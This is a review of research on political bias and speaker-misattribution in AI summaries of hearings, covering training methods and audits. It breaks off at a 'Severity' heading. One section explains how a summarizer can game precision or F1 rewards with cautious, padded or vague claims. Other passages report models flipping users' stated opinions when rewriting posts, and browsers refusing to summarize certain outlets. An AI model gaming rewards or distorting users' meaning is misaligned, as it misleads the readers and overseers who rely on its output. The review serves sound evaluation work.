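In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve short Twitter posts or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, with instructions to write clearly and concisely "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, then jointly estimated whether each text was for or against its topic. An opinion flip occurred when the classifiers placed the original and the rewrite on different sides.

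The table gives the share of texts that flipped in each direction for Google's small open-weight Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma, for to against | Gemma, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving posts** | | | | |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
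| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| **Drafting posts from arguments** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2.2% | 43.5% | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |

On most of these topics, flips went mainly towards the position American liberals usually take. Nuclear energy doesn't fit that pattern well, and posts about Trump flipped about equally often in both directions. GPT-5.6 Luna changed far fewer opinions than Gemma, but it still turned about one in five arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it, and almost never did the opposite.

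Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions and compared these with the changes the models made when improving posts. They included only rewrites that stayed on the original side, where the opinion could still grow stronger or weaker. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41. Atheism was an exception, because the models expressed favourable opinions of it but tended to make other people's posts about it less favourable. A model's stated opinions are therefore some guide to how it edits, but they can't replace a direct test.

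Some of the flips may be only changes of tone. Posts against feminism are often sneering, and "improving" one usually makes it politer, which a classifier might mistake for support. The classifiers were right about only 82% of the human posts on feminism and 83% of the arguments on gun control. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had got right, but they couldn't screen the rewrites the same way.

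Telling a model to adopt a conservative viewpoint weakened and eventually reversed the shift in favour of abortion. This suggests that the measure responds to real political differences, but politeness could still account for some of the flips. Having people read a sample of the flipped posts on each topic would settle whether it does.

In hearings, the risk is greatest when someone asks a model to tidy up a rambling statement before summarizing it. A witness who opposes a bill in clumsy or angry language faces much the same risk as the people who wrote those posts.

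The same researchers found a tilt towards the right in a commercial product, X's "Explain this post" feature, in which xAI's model Grok adds context to what a user wrote. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast the feature's published instructions, ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements of context. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the statements supported the post's position and 4% opposed it.

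One line in the instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", explained most of the difference. When the researchers removed it, they no longer found a statistically significant bias. A product's political lean can therefore depend on a sentence in its prompt, which a test of the underlying model won't detect.

### Trump, Biden and the choice of words

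Comparing parties is difficult because their members say different things. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) avoided this problem by changing only the politician's name in news articles. It used 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. It replaced Trump's name with Biden's and Biden's with Trump's, or either name with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. Four summarizers of the time then summarized the original and altered articles.

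The three abstractive summarizers, which write new sentences, named Trump less often than they named anyone else in the same article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about him. Leaving that word out of a summary of a hearing can change who is accused, as when "the Trump administration withheld the report" becomes "Trump withheld the report."

Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries are "anti-Trump", and their comparisons support them. The summarizers also named Bush, another Republican, more often than Trump, so party can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the developers trained these three summarizers on news from 2007 to 2015, before Trump had an administration. This would also explain why most of them tended to call Biden "Vice President" even in articles from 2021.

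The differences may also be small. With this many articles, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the paper reports significance levels but not the sizes of the differences. Today's language models are also very different from these summarizers, so the results are now much less useful than the method, which is the basis of the swap tests that auditors can run on a current system.

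*When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) measured the political lean of the language several well-known models used to summarize 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The summaries leaned towards the Democrats, with the largest differences on the researchers' scale for guns (9.49%) and healthcare (6.14%).

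Politically slanted wording is different from misattribution. A summary that writes "gun safety" where a senator said "gun control" may sound more Democratic while reporting her position correctly. It still changes her words, and the choice between those phrases is part of the political argument. A summary in neutral language could still credit every argument to the wrong senator.

### Less slant in AI browsers

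The most recent of the news studies, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, suggests the opposite. It collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles in February and March 2026, using the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, as an ordinary user would. The articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning US outlets.

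On average, the articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Accuracy varied little with the outlet's politics. In Edge, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets, 88.4% for centrist outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning outlets. The differences in the other two browsers were slightly larger but not statistically significant. Fox News, The Guardian and the right-wing channel OANN had the least accurate summaries, while Reason and MSNBC had the most accurate, so neither side did consistently better.

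The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to rate the slant of each article and its summary. Summaries were usually no more slanted than the article. About 95% of ideologically neutral articles got neutral summaries. The table shows how often a slanted article got a less slanted summary, averaged over the three browsers.

| Slant of the article | Articles | Summary less slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% |
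| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

In the last two rows, the summaries appear skewed against Republicans. They removed praise of Republicans much more often than criticism, while they treated praise and criticism of Democrats about equally. The researchers read a sample of 20 articles and attributed the difference partly to how the articles were written, rather than to political bias. Praise often consisted of framing and selective emphasis, which are easy to lose in a summary. Criticism of Republicans was often the whole subject of an article, so a summary couldn't leave it out, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme.

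Labelling errors may also contribute. Only 6% of the articles were favourable to Republicans, so a few neutral articles mislabelled as favourable would make up a noticeable share of that group, and their neutral summaries would appear to have dropped praise. This can't be the full explanation, because articles favourable to Democrats were even rarer and showed a much weaker pattern.

Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Edge usually introduces its text as a clear and concise summary. It wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased in how strongly it tones down pro-Republican content.

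The researchers had planned to include the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the outlets that the browsers would summarize, and they leave out this difference in treatment.

Among 880 sentences that the researchers checked by hand, attribution errors were the most common kind of inaccuracy. They accounted for 11 of the 19 contradicted sentences and 40 of the 144 unverifiable ones, together about 6% of all 880. Many arose when a summary merged different people's claims. Only nine claims in the sample were completely invented.

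The researchers didn't compare these attribution errors by the party of the person misreported, and 51 errors would be too few for a reliable comparison. Equal accuracy across outlets doesn't show that the errors are balanced between parties either, because Fox News quotes Democrats and MSNBC quotes Republicans. A summarizer that misquoted one party in both outlets' coverage could still be equally accurate for each outlet.

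It is also doubtful that a summary of a hearing should reduce slant. Readers of a news summary may be better off without the reporter's own bias, but the slant in a hearing belongs to the speakers, and the summary is meant to report it. The browsers reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. A summary that toned down a furious witness's anger would make her testimony less forceful, and if one party's witnesses were angrier than the other's, that party's testimony would be weakened more.

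### Scores that differ by side

A gap between parties can also come from the software that grades the summaries. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, gave 11 models sets of about ten opinion passages that alternated between left and right, and asked for one sentence on what each side argued. The passages covered 907 controversies from The Flip Side, a newsletter that publishes its own summary of each side. The researchers tested each set once with a left-leaning passage first and once with a right-leaning one first, to cancel out effects of order.

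Whether summaries of the left or the right scored higher depended on the metric. Most models scored higher for the left on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, and on BLEURT, a similar metric. Most scored higher for the right on SummaC and AlignScore, which estimate whether the source supports a summary. GPT-4o's summaries, for example, scored 62.3 for the left and 61.6 for the right on BERTScore, but 41.0 and 51.8 on AlignScore. ROUGE, which only counts shared words, showed few differences.

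Both results could be correct, because the metrics measure different things. BERTScore and BLEURT compared the models' sentences with the newsletter's summaries, while SummaC and AlignScore compared them with the original passages. But all four metrics rely on language models, and Deas and McKeown suspect those models have political biases of their own.

Six political science students rated summaries by three of the models. On average, they rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than the newsletter's own for stance, strength of opinion and reasoning. The researchers' automatic scores for stance and strength barely correlated with the students' ratings.

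Cunningham and colleagues found that some models cover left-of-centre groups in the European Parliament more fully, a gap they could measure only after addressing speaking order. Part of this gap may come from BERTScore, the metric they used to score the summaries, which favoured the left in Deas and McKeown's test. The difference in that test was small, and the texts were single English sentences about US politics, so it may not carry over to long debates in twenty languages. Human ratings of a sample of speeches from each party group would show how much of the gap comes from the metric.

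## Building and training summarizers to attribute correctly

A developer can reduce attribution errors by building software around a model or by training the model. The software approach needs no training data, so a legislature or newsroom can use it with whatever model it already has. Training takes more work, but it may reduce errors that software can't detect, such as a misleading verb.

### Keeping a speaker on every claim

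A design that ties each claim to its speaker has five steps:

1. Software numbers every turn in the transcript and keeps the speaker's name beside it.
2. A model lists the attributed claims, with the numbers of the turns that support each one.
3. A model writes the summary from this list alone, without seeing the transcript.
4. Software searches the cited turns for the exact words of every quotation.
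5. A model judge compares each claim in the finished summary with the turns it cites.

For the first day of the invented bridge hearing, the list might look like this:

| Turns | Speaker | Act | Content | Whose view or words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member A | suggested in a question | The agency knew in March | Member A's |
| 1–2 | Witness | denied | The agency knew in March | The witness's |
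| 2 | Witness | said | The agency learned of the crack in May | The witness's |
| 3 | Member B | quoted | The delay was "indefensible" | An inspector's |
| 3 | Member B | disagreed | With the inspector | Member B's |

The model supplies only the turn numbers, and software copies the speaker's name from the transcript. For a denial, the model cites both the question and the answer.

Extraction prompts written for ordinary meetings can omit who said what. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) uses a prompt that requires each fact and its context and allows no other fields, so there is no separate field for the speaker. The prompt also has the model skip acknowledgments such as "OK" and "Right", but in testimony, "Right" may be a witness's entire answer to a leading question.

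Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) use a more cautious filter in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*. They prompt a model to keep every line unless it is pure filler, so questions, answers, names and dates should survive. But human annotators found that the filter deleted too much from European Parliament debates.

Each step catches or prevents different errors.

| Step | Catches or prevents | Lets through |
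|---|---|---|
| Numbered turns | Citations to turns that don't exist | Wrong names in the transcript |
| Extraction with turn numbers | A name that doesn't match the cited turn | Missed statements, misread pronouns, embedded speech credited to the person quoting it |
| Writing from the list alone | Details from the model's memory or from elsewhere in the hearing | Merged speakers, dropped hedges, loaded verbs |
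| Quotation matching | Invented or altered quotations, and real ones cited to the wrong turn | Quotations cut so that their meaning changes |
| Final check | Many wrong speakers and plain contradictions | Subtle changes of meaning, omissions, later corrections |

A summary can cite the correct turn and still distort what was said. "The witness conceded that the agency learned of the crack in May (turn 2)" has the right speaker, date and turn but a loaded verb. Because the sentence contains no quotation to match, only the final check could catch the error, and the judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested were close to chance at spotting changed meaning. A developer can avoid much of this problem by making the summarizer use the verb in the "Act" column, though the prose will be duller.

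Exact matching can also accept a misleading quotation. If a witness says "I wouldn't say the agency was negligent", a search for "the agency was negligent" succeeds. The software should pass the whole sentence to the final check, along with the quotation. It should also search only the cited turn, because short phrases such as "I agree" may occur dozens of times in a hearing.

A witness may also correct himself. If he says in turn 40 that the agency actually learned of the crack in late April, the claim citing turn 2 still matches its source, so the judge also needs his later remarks on the subject.

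A judge of attribution should answer several narrow questions instead of giving one verdict. Farzi and colleagues' deposition tool grades each citation separately for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. Similarly, the judge could give separate answers about the speaker, the speech act, the content and the polarity.

Feeding errors back to the model can help without any training. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had GPT-5.4 mini explain strategy decisions in motor races. Software then identified the claims that contradicted the race data and the facts the model had left out, and the model revised its text. The share of claims supported by the data rose from 64% to 88%. Race data provide a complete list of the relevant facts, but for a hearing someone has to make that list, and any errors or gaps in it limit the quality of the revisions.

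Nobody appears to have published a test of this full design on hearings, debates or depositions. It would probably help most with wrong names and invented quotations, which software can check mechanically, and least with omissions and loaded paraphrases.

### Fine-tuning on checked summaries

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make text like the good summaries it is shown more probable. The examples can also include bad summaries with the faulty words marked. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 111,897 such examples for *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and short chats, and GPT-4o marked any passage that didn't match the source. Chats were harder to summarize than news. GPT-4o marked at least one error in 30% of the chat summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the best of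 the four on chats, compared with 17% and 25% of its summaries for two sets of news articles.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using the marked errors. Two of them add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For a marked word to which the model gives probability p, the terms are:

gradient ascent: ε × log(p)

unlikelihood training: −ε × log(1 − p)

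Here ε sets how much the bad examples count. Both terms shrink as the word becomes less probable. But log(p) has no lower limit, so gradient ascent always rewards lowering p further. This may explain why gradient ascent destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text unless ε was tiny. The unlikelihood term levels off at zero once the model stops using the word. The remaining method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

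The gains were modest. On chats, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency with the source after fine-tuning on good summaries alone. Gradient ascent raised this to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. GPT-4o both marked the training errors and gave these scores, so part of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's scoring tendencies. AlignScore, a separate metric, also rose from 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.93.

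In one printed example, Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the store's address. The model trained only on good summaries wrote that Robert helped "by providing the address", the kind of error that matters in a hearing. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both corrected this, but the task vector version wrote that Pam provided the address, which she never does in the chat.

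Sood and colleagues used material much closer to legislative proceedings. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on five collections of meetings, including European Parliament debates and city council meetings. When they gave each collection an equal share of the training data and increased the total sixteenfold, the summaries covered 51% of the facts in the human-written minutes, up from 43%. But the share of the summaries' claims that the transcript supported fell from 71% to 64%, with the largest drop for the European Parliament.

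The training examples may have taught the model to invent information. About a quarter of the European Parliament transcripts were too long for the training set-up and were cut to 65% of their content. The minutes still covered the whole session, so the model was trained to report outcomes missing from its input. Sood and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the decline. If the training summaries cite turn numbers, a developer could easily avoid the problem by deleting every claim that cites turns outside the input.

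Their experiments also suggest how to handle scarce material such as public depositions. Repeating the small collections so that each collection made up an equal share of the training data raised the overlap with human-written minutes from 0.28 to 0.45 for a small collection of academic meetings, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.65 for the large city council collection.

None of these scores measured attribution separately. Official minutes may even be poor training data for attribution, because they sometimes omit the speaker. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a model on summaries of proceedings after people had checked those summaries for correct attribution. Doing so would also require keeping the model from memorizing names, since a model fine-tuned on French debates sometimes credited quotes to people who appeared in its training data. Giving the speakers different invented names in each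 training example would probably help.

### Preference pairs with swapped speakers

A preference pair consists of two summaries of the same source, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by minimizing:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the model's current probability of giving a summary, p₀ is its probability before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen summary gains probability relative to the rejected one.

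Preference pairs for attribution are easy to make by editing a correct summary. The chosen summary might read "Member A suggested that the agency knew in March. The witness denied it." Swapping the speakers produces the rejected version "The witness suggested that the agency knew in March. Member A denied it." Another rejected version reverses the witness's stance by changing the second sentence to "The witness confirmed it."

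In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested a similar method. They replaced names and other details in good summaries with false ones, paraphrased some sentences and added unsupported information, then trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals.

| Model size | Faithfulness before training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
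| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The advantage over fine-tuning disappeared at 3 billion parameters, which is discouraging for improving large models this way. However, the larger models had little room to improve on that test, and a long hearing would leave them more. Replacing names and details without otherwise altering sentences gave the smallest model a score of 0.71, which was 0.02 below fine-tuning. Pairs that differ only in a swapped name might therefore not be enough, although such a small gap on one tiny model could be chance.

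*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) reports the test closest to politics. Llama 3.1 8B summarized what the left or the right argued on a topic. Another model scored several summaries of each set of articles for coverage and faithfulness, and the higher-scoring ones became the chosen examples for training. The training set had 1,716 pairs of left and right articles. Human annotators then counted the key points in summaries from the test set.

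| Method | Key points covered | Share of the summary's points that were faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.7% | 64.2% |
| Choosing the best of nine summaries | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| Preference training | 43.7% | 72.4% |

Choosing the best of nine summaries achieved most of the gain in coverage without any training, so an editor who can't train a model could still benefit. Preference training added more to faithfulness. Ri and colleagues also wrote summaries with reversed arguments, such as one in which critics of Ron DeSantis praised his election police. They used these only to test metrics, and the obvious next experiment would be to use them as rejected examples in preference training.

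A model trained on badly made pairs of preferred and rejected summaries can learn the wrong lesson. If the rejected summaries usually reverse a speaker's stance by adding "not", the model may learn to avoid denials. If they are usually longer, it may learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to compare two narratives, builds some rejected answers by swapping in wrong items from the same two narratives. For a hearing, this would mean replacing the correct speaker with someone else who spoke there.

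A stricter method would use each pair of summaries twice. The second time, the developer would swap two speakers' names throughout the transcript, making the rejected summary the correct one. Each summary would then be chosen once and rejected once, so a model couldn't use wording or length to pick the correct one. It also couldn't rely on what Republicans or Democrats usually say. The method works best for speakers in similar roles, since a phrase like "my agency" still identifies a witness after the names are swapped.

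Huang and colleagues object that artificial errors often don't resemble the ones models make. *SCOPE* (2025) partly addresses this by generating its rejected texts with language models instead of editing good ones by rule. It fine-tunes a model on half of the data, then mixes that model's predictions with another language model's to generate unfaithful texts for the other half. For hearings, the best rejected examples may be real misattributions that clerks have found and corrected.

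Some evidence suggests that preference training can teach a model to identify who is speaking, but it comes from transcription. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) transcribes clinical interviews and labels each speaker as doctor or patient. On 29 test interviews, it got the role right 97.3% of the time, and its diarization error rate was 11.9%, compared with 48.5% for the version without preference training. Some of this improvement probably came from stopping the model from repeating itself in loops. Identifying speakers is also much easier with two people in fixed roles than with a committee.

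*SynClaimEval* (2025) has a prompt for corrupting claims by reversing them, swapping people or misattributing support, and its source texts include city council meetings. It studies how well models verify claims, not how to train summarizers. Nobody appears to have trained a summarizer on swapped speakers or reversed stances in hearings, parliamentary debates or depositions.

### Rewards for faithful attribution

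In reinforcement learning, a model writes summaries, software gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several summaries of the same source and compares each one's reward with the group's average. This suits attribution because no one has to write an ideal summary, but the results depend on how well the reward measures correct attribution.

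Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, used GRPO to train a summarizer for chats and Chinese customer service conversations, partly because models misattribute responsibility to speakers. The reward combines BERTScore, ROUGE, a length score and a model judge's grade, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 1. Faithfulness makes up 20% of the judge's grade. If all the parts use the same scale, faithfulness contributes only about 7% of the total reward, while BERTScore and ROUGE, which barely change when a speaker is swapped, contribute more than half.

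Mei and colleagues report clear gains in faithfulness on the English chats, while their ROUGE and BERTScore results only matched those of strong existing methods. But their reward would need changes for testimony. It bases 30% of the judge's grade on implied attitudes and motives, which would encourage a model to report what a witness seemed to feel. A deposition summary could then attribute statements to witnesses that they never made.

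Rewards for citations are a better starting point. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports with sources, uses this formula:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 of the claims + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real source

For each claim, a judge checks whether the cited passages support it and are relevant. A claim with no citation gets no credit for support if the judge decides that it needed one. The same rule could apply to a sentence that omits a speaker. The second part of the formula would need a smaller weight for hearing summaries, though, because a summary could cite real turns unrelated to its claims and still score 0.4.

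In *MCite-RL* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct answers about documents raised the precision of its citations slightly, but the improvement soon levelled off. Adding an explicit reward for citations raised precision further, including on types of material outside the training data. Like the chat experiments, this provides little evidence about long proceedings. No published study seems to have used reinforcement learning to improve attribution in them.

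### How a model can game the reward

Suppose a hearing contains 30 important statements. One summary attributes 20 of them to speakers and gets 18 right. A more cautious summary attributes only five, all correctly. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.72 for the first summary and about 0.29 for the second.

| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 credited, 18 correctly | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
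| 5 credited, all correctly | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A reward based on precision alone would train the model to write cautious summaries. Something similar already happens without such training. In Santillana's test, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision in Portuguese, 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last on F1. Average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when they were asked to state every fact.

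The sum of precision and recall is a less safe reward than F1 because a summary can score well by making very few claims. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summarizer for the memory of AI agents, uses a reward of precision plus recall, minus a penalty for length. If a source had 30 important statements, a summary with a single correct claim would score 1.00 + 0.03 = 1.03 before the penalty. A summary that credited 30 statements and got half of them right would score 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, and the length penalty would widen the gap. Under F1, the first summary would score 0.06 and the second 0.50.

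Models can also raise their reward by making true but useless claims. Chen and colleagues used different rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions. GPT-4o then compared the new answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct facts per answer | Judge preferred the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
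| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one fact about him, followed by a long list of facts about immigration law. A summarizer could similarly pad a summary with trivial statements such as "The chair thanked the witness" and "Member B asked for a glass of water". If recall counts only statements from a list made in advance, these remarks can't raise it, but they can still raise precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which deals with rewards that models game by trying to satisfy a checklist, requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary.

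Vague attribution is harder to prevent. "Some members said the agency had been slow" is almost impossible to get wrong because it names no one. Suppose the cautious summary adds 15 important statements worded this way. If the scorer counts them as correct, precision is 1.00, recall is 20/30 and F1 is 0.80, which is higher than the F1 of the summary that names its speakers and gets 18 of 20 right. If the scorer counts them as failed attributions, precision drops to 5/20, recall to 5/30 and F1 to 0.20.

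When the transcript names a speaker, the scorer should give credit only if the summary names them too. It needs exceptions for unidentified speakers and for accurate groupings, such as "all four contractors opposed the closure". A model may learn to exploit those exceptions, so someone should read a sample of high-scoring summaries during training.

### Penalties for gaps between parties

A reward can be high on average while one party's statements go missing. A developer could subtract a penalty for this:

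reward = F1 − λ × |recall for the majority − recall for the minority|

Suppose 20 of the 30 important statements come from the majority and 10 from the minority. The lopsided and even summaries below each attribute 20 statements, 18 of them correctly. The reduced summary attributes nine, all correctly.

| Summary | Majority statements reported | Minority statements reported | F1 | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 1 |
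|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 15 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Even | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reduced | 6 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The even summary always earns the higher reward, but a model may not easily learn to write it. With λ = 1, a model that writes the lopsided summary can raise its reward from 0.27 to 0.46 by dropping nine of the majority's statements, without reporting anything more from the minority. Two-level hierarchical summarization sometimes evened out coverage in the same unhelpful way. Adding a reward for whichever party's recall is lower would avoid this, because dropping the other party's statements would gain nothing.

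The penalty should also cover precision, or the model could close the coverage gap by guessing at what the minority said. A developer should average the gaps over many hearings, because in a hearing with ten minority statements, a single omission lowers that side's recall by ten percentage points.

A more basic objection is that equal coverage can distort an unequal debate. If eleven engineers testify that a bridge is unsafe and one lobbyist says it is safe, a summary that gives each side half the space misrepresents the evidence. The formula above compares the share of each side's statements that the summary reports, so it doesn't require equal space. An equal split would be nine statements from each party, which is 45% of the majority's statements and 90% of the minority's.

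People who favour equal space reasonably reply that the chair often chooses the witnesses, so a majority can call six and allow the minority one. A proportional summary then passes that advantage on to readers. In a criminal trial, the defence may call nobody and rely on a few admissions won in cross-examination, which are no less important if the prosecution called twenty witnesses.

Proportional coverage also depends on what one counts. If ten members repeat the same argument, they have made ten statements but only one point. Sood and colleagues had a similar problem when balancing their training data, because equal numbers of meetings gave one collection about four times as much text as another. Counting distinct points seems fairest for a hearing, because neither side gains coverage by repeating itself. The summary can still report how many people made each point.

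Equal recall of distinct points is probably the best default for training. The summary should also include every side's main position and every direct denial of an accusation, however few people voiced them. It should say how many people took each position, as in "eleven of the twelve witnesses", so that it can include a lone lobbyist's view without making that view seem widely shared.

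## Auditing a summarizer in use

A summarizer that scored well in training may still misreport one party more than the other when a legislature uses it with different microphones, a different prompt and different members. To check for this, an auditor draws a sample of real summaries, has people grade them and compares the grades by party. The auditor should write down the plan first, because dropping a few hearings or redefining an error after seeing the results can easily create or hide a partisan gap.

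### Choosing what to test

An audit applies only to one combination of model version, prompt, settings and transcription software, because changing any of them can change the errors. The auditor should record the exact model version as well as the product name, since companies sometimes update the model behind a name without telling users. The auditor should also save every transcript, prompt and summary.

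Sometimes a provider withdraws a version altogether. At the IPU's meeting in Rome in May 2026, officials heard that a provider had switched off one parliament's model two weeks earlier, so the parliament had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. An office that had kept its audit sample could run the replacement on the same hearings and would only have to grade the new summaries.

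The auditor then lists every proceeding from the chosen period, sorts the list into groups, for example by type of proceeding, and draws at random from each group. In a Canadian presentation at a ParlAmericas (2026) staff meeting, the presenters reported that they had expected consistent gains from automatic transcription, but its performance varied, including between debates and committees. Speakers who mixed English and French also caused difficulty, so a bilingual parliament should also sample by language.

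The chair's party can also skew a comparison between parties. IPU's *Creation of draft summary reports based on transcripts of parliamentary sessions* (2024) describes a tool planned by the Italian Senate. The tool is meant to summarize each speech in proportion to its length, but to especially preserve what the Speaker or committee chair says. A model that followed these instructions would give extra coverage to whichever party held the chair. If the auditor sampled only committees chaired by one party, this would look like a preference for that party. Where one party holds every chair, the auditor can leave the chairs' statements out of the party comparison or add hearings from a session when the other party was in control.

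A convenient collection of hearings may not suit an audit's purpose. Of the first six New York City Council hearings on Hearing Hearings' index, four are about the executive budget. The Council is also heavily Democratic, so the collection would be useful for finding common errors but contain too few Republican statements to compare the parties.

### Drawing claims and missing statements

For each summary, the auditor lists the attributed claims and randomly picks the same number from each party. Witnesses need their own rule, such as counting them with the party that called them. The auditor puts disputed statements that name no speaker on a separate list.

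An auditor can't find omissions from the summary alone, so they have to list the important statements in the transcript before reading the summary. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) uses a model to draft such a list. For its private meetings, human reviewers then compare the list with the transcript and look for missing decisions, weak context and topics with the wrong boundaries. For a hearing, reviewers should also check every speaker's name and confirm that the list includes every direct denial. The list should be drafted by a different model from the one under audit, because the same model might miss the same statements twice.

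People should do the final check for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested model judges on AI-written clinical notes and tried five kinds of remedy for missed omissions, including more votes, different wording and letting software rewrite the prompt. None made the judges usable on single notes. But people also miss many errors. In an experiment the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

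An auditor can measure how often annotators miss errors by planting errors in some of the summaries, equally for each party. If the annotators catch 30 of 100 planted errors and report an error rate of 2%, the true rate may be closer to 7%. If they catch 40 of the planted errors about one party and 20 of those about the other, the audit itself is skewed by party because it misses more errors about the second.

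### Grading by people who disagree

At least two annotators should grade each claim, including one from each side of politics. They see "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" instead of names, with party labels removed. The content may still reveal a speaker's party, so the auditor can ask annotators afterwards to guess each speaker's party, then check whether they graded differently when they guessed right.

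The annotators should also grade before seeing any model judge's verdict. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that fact-checkers made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They recommended letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the uncertain ones. That may be sensible for routine checks, but an audit has to find the errors that a model judge confidently accepts.

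Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators grade 1,000 claims and each marks 50 as wrong, but they agree on only 25 of those. They agree on 95% of all claims, because both passed 925 of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. The auditor should report kappa and the number of disputed errors. Comparing pairs of annotators from the same side with pairs from opposite sides is also useful. If only the mixed pairs disagree, the instructions probably leave too much room for political judgment.

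More annotators don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. Experts checked 20 of the marked passages for each type of error and found no error in slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked a passage as wrong when they couldn't quickly find the information in the source. A hearing transcript is much longer, so annotators need the relevant turns in front of them, and someone should recheck every claim they mark as wrong.

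### Severity

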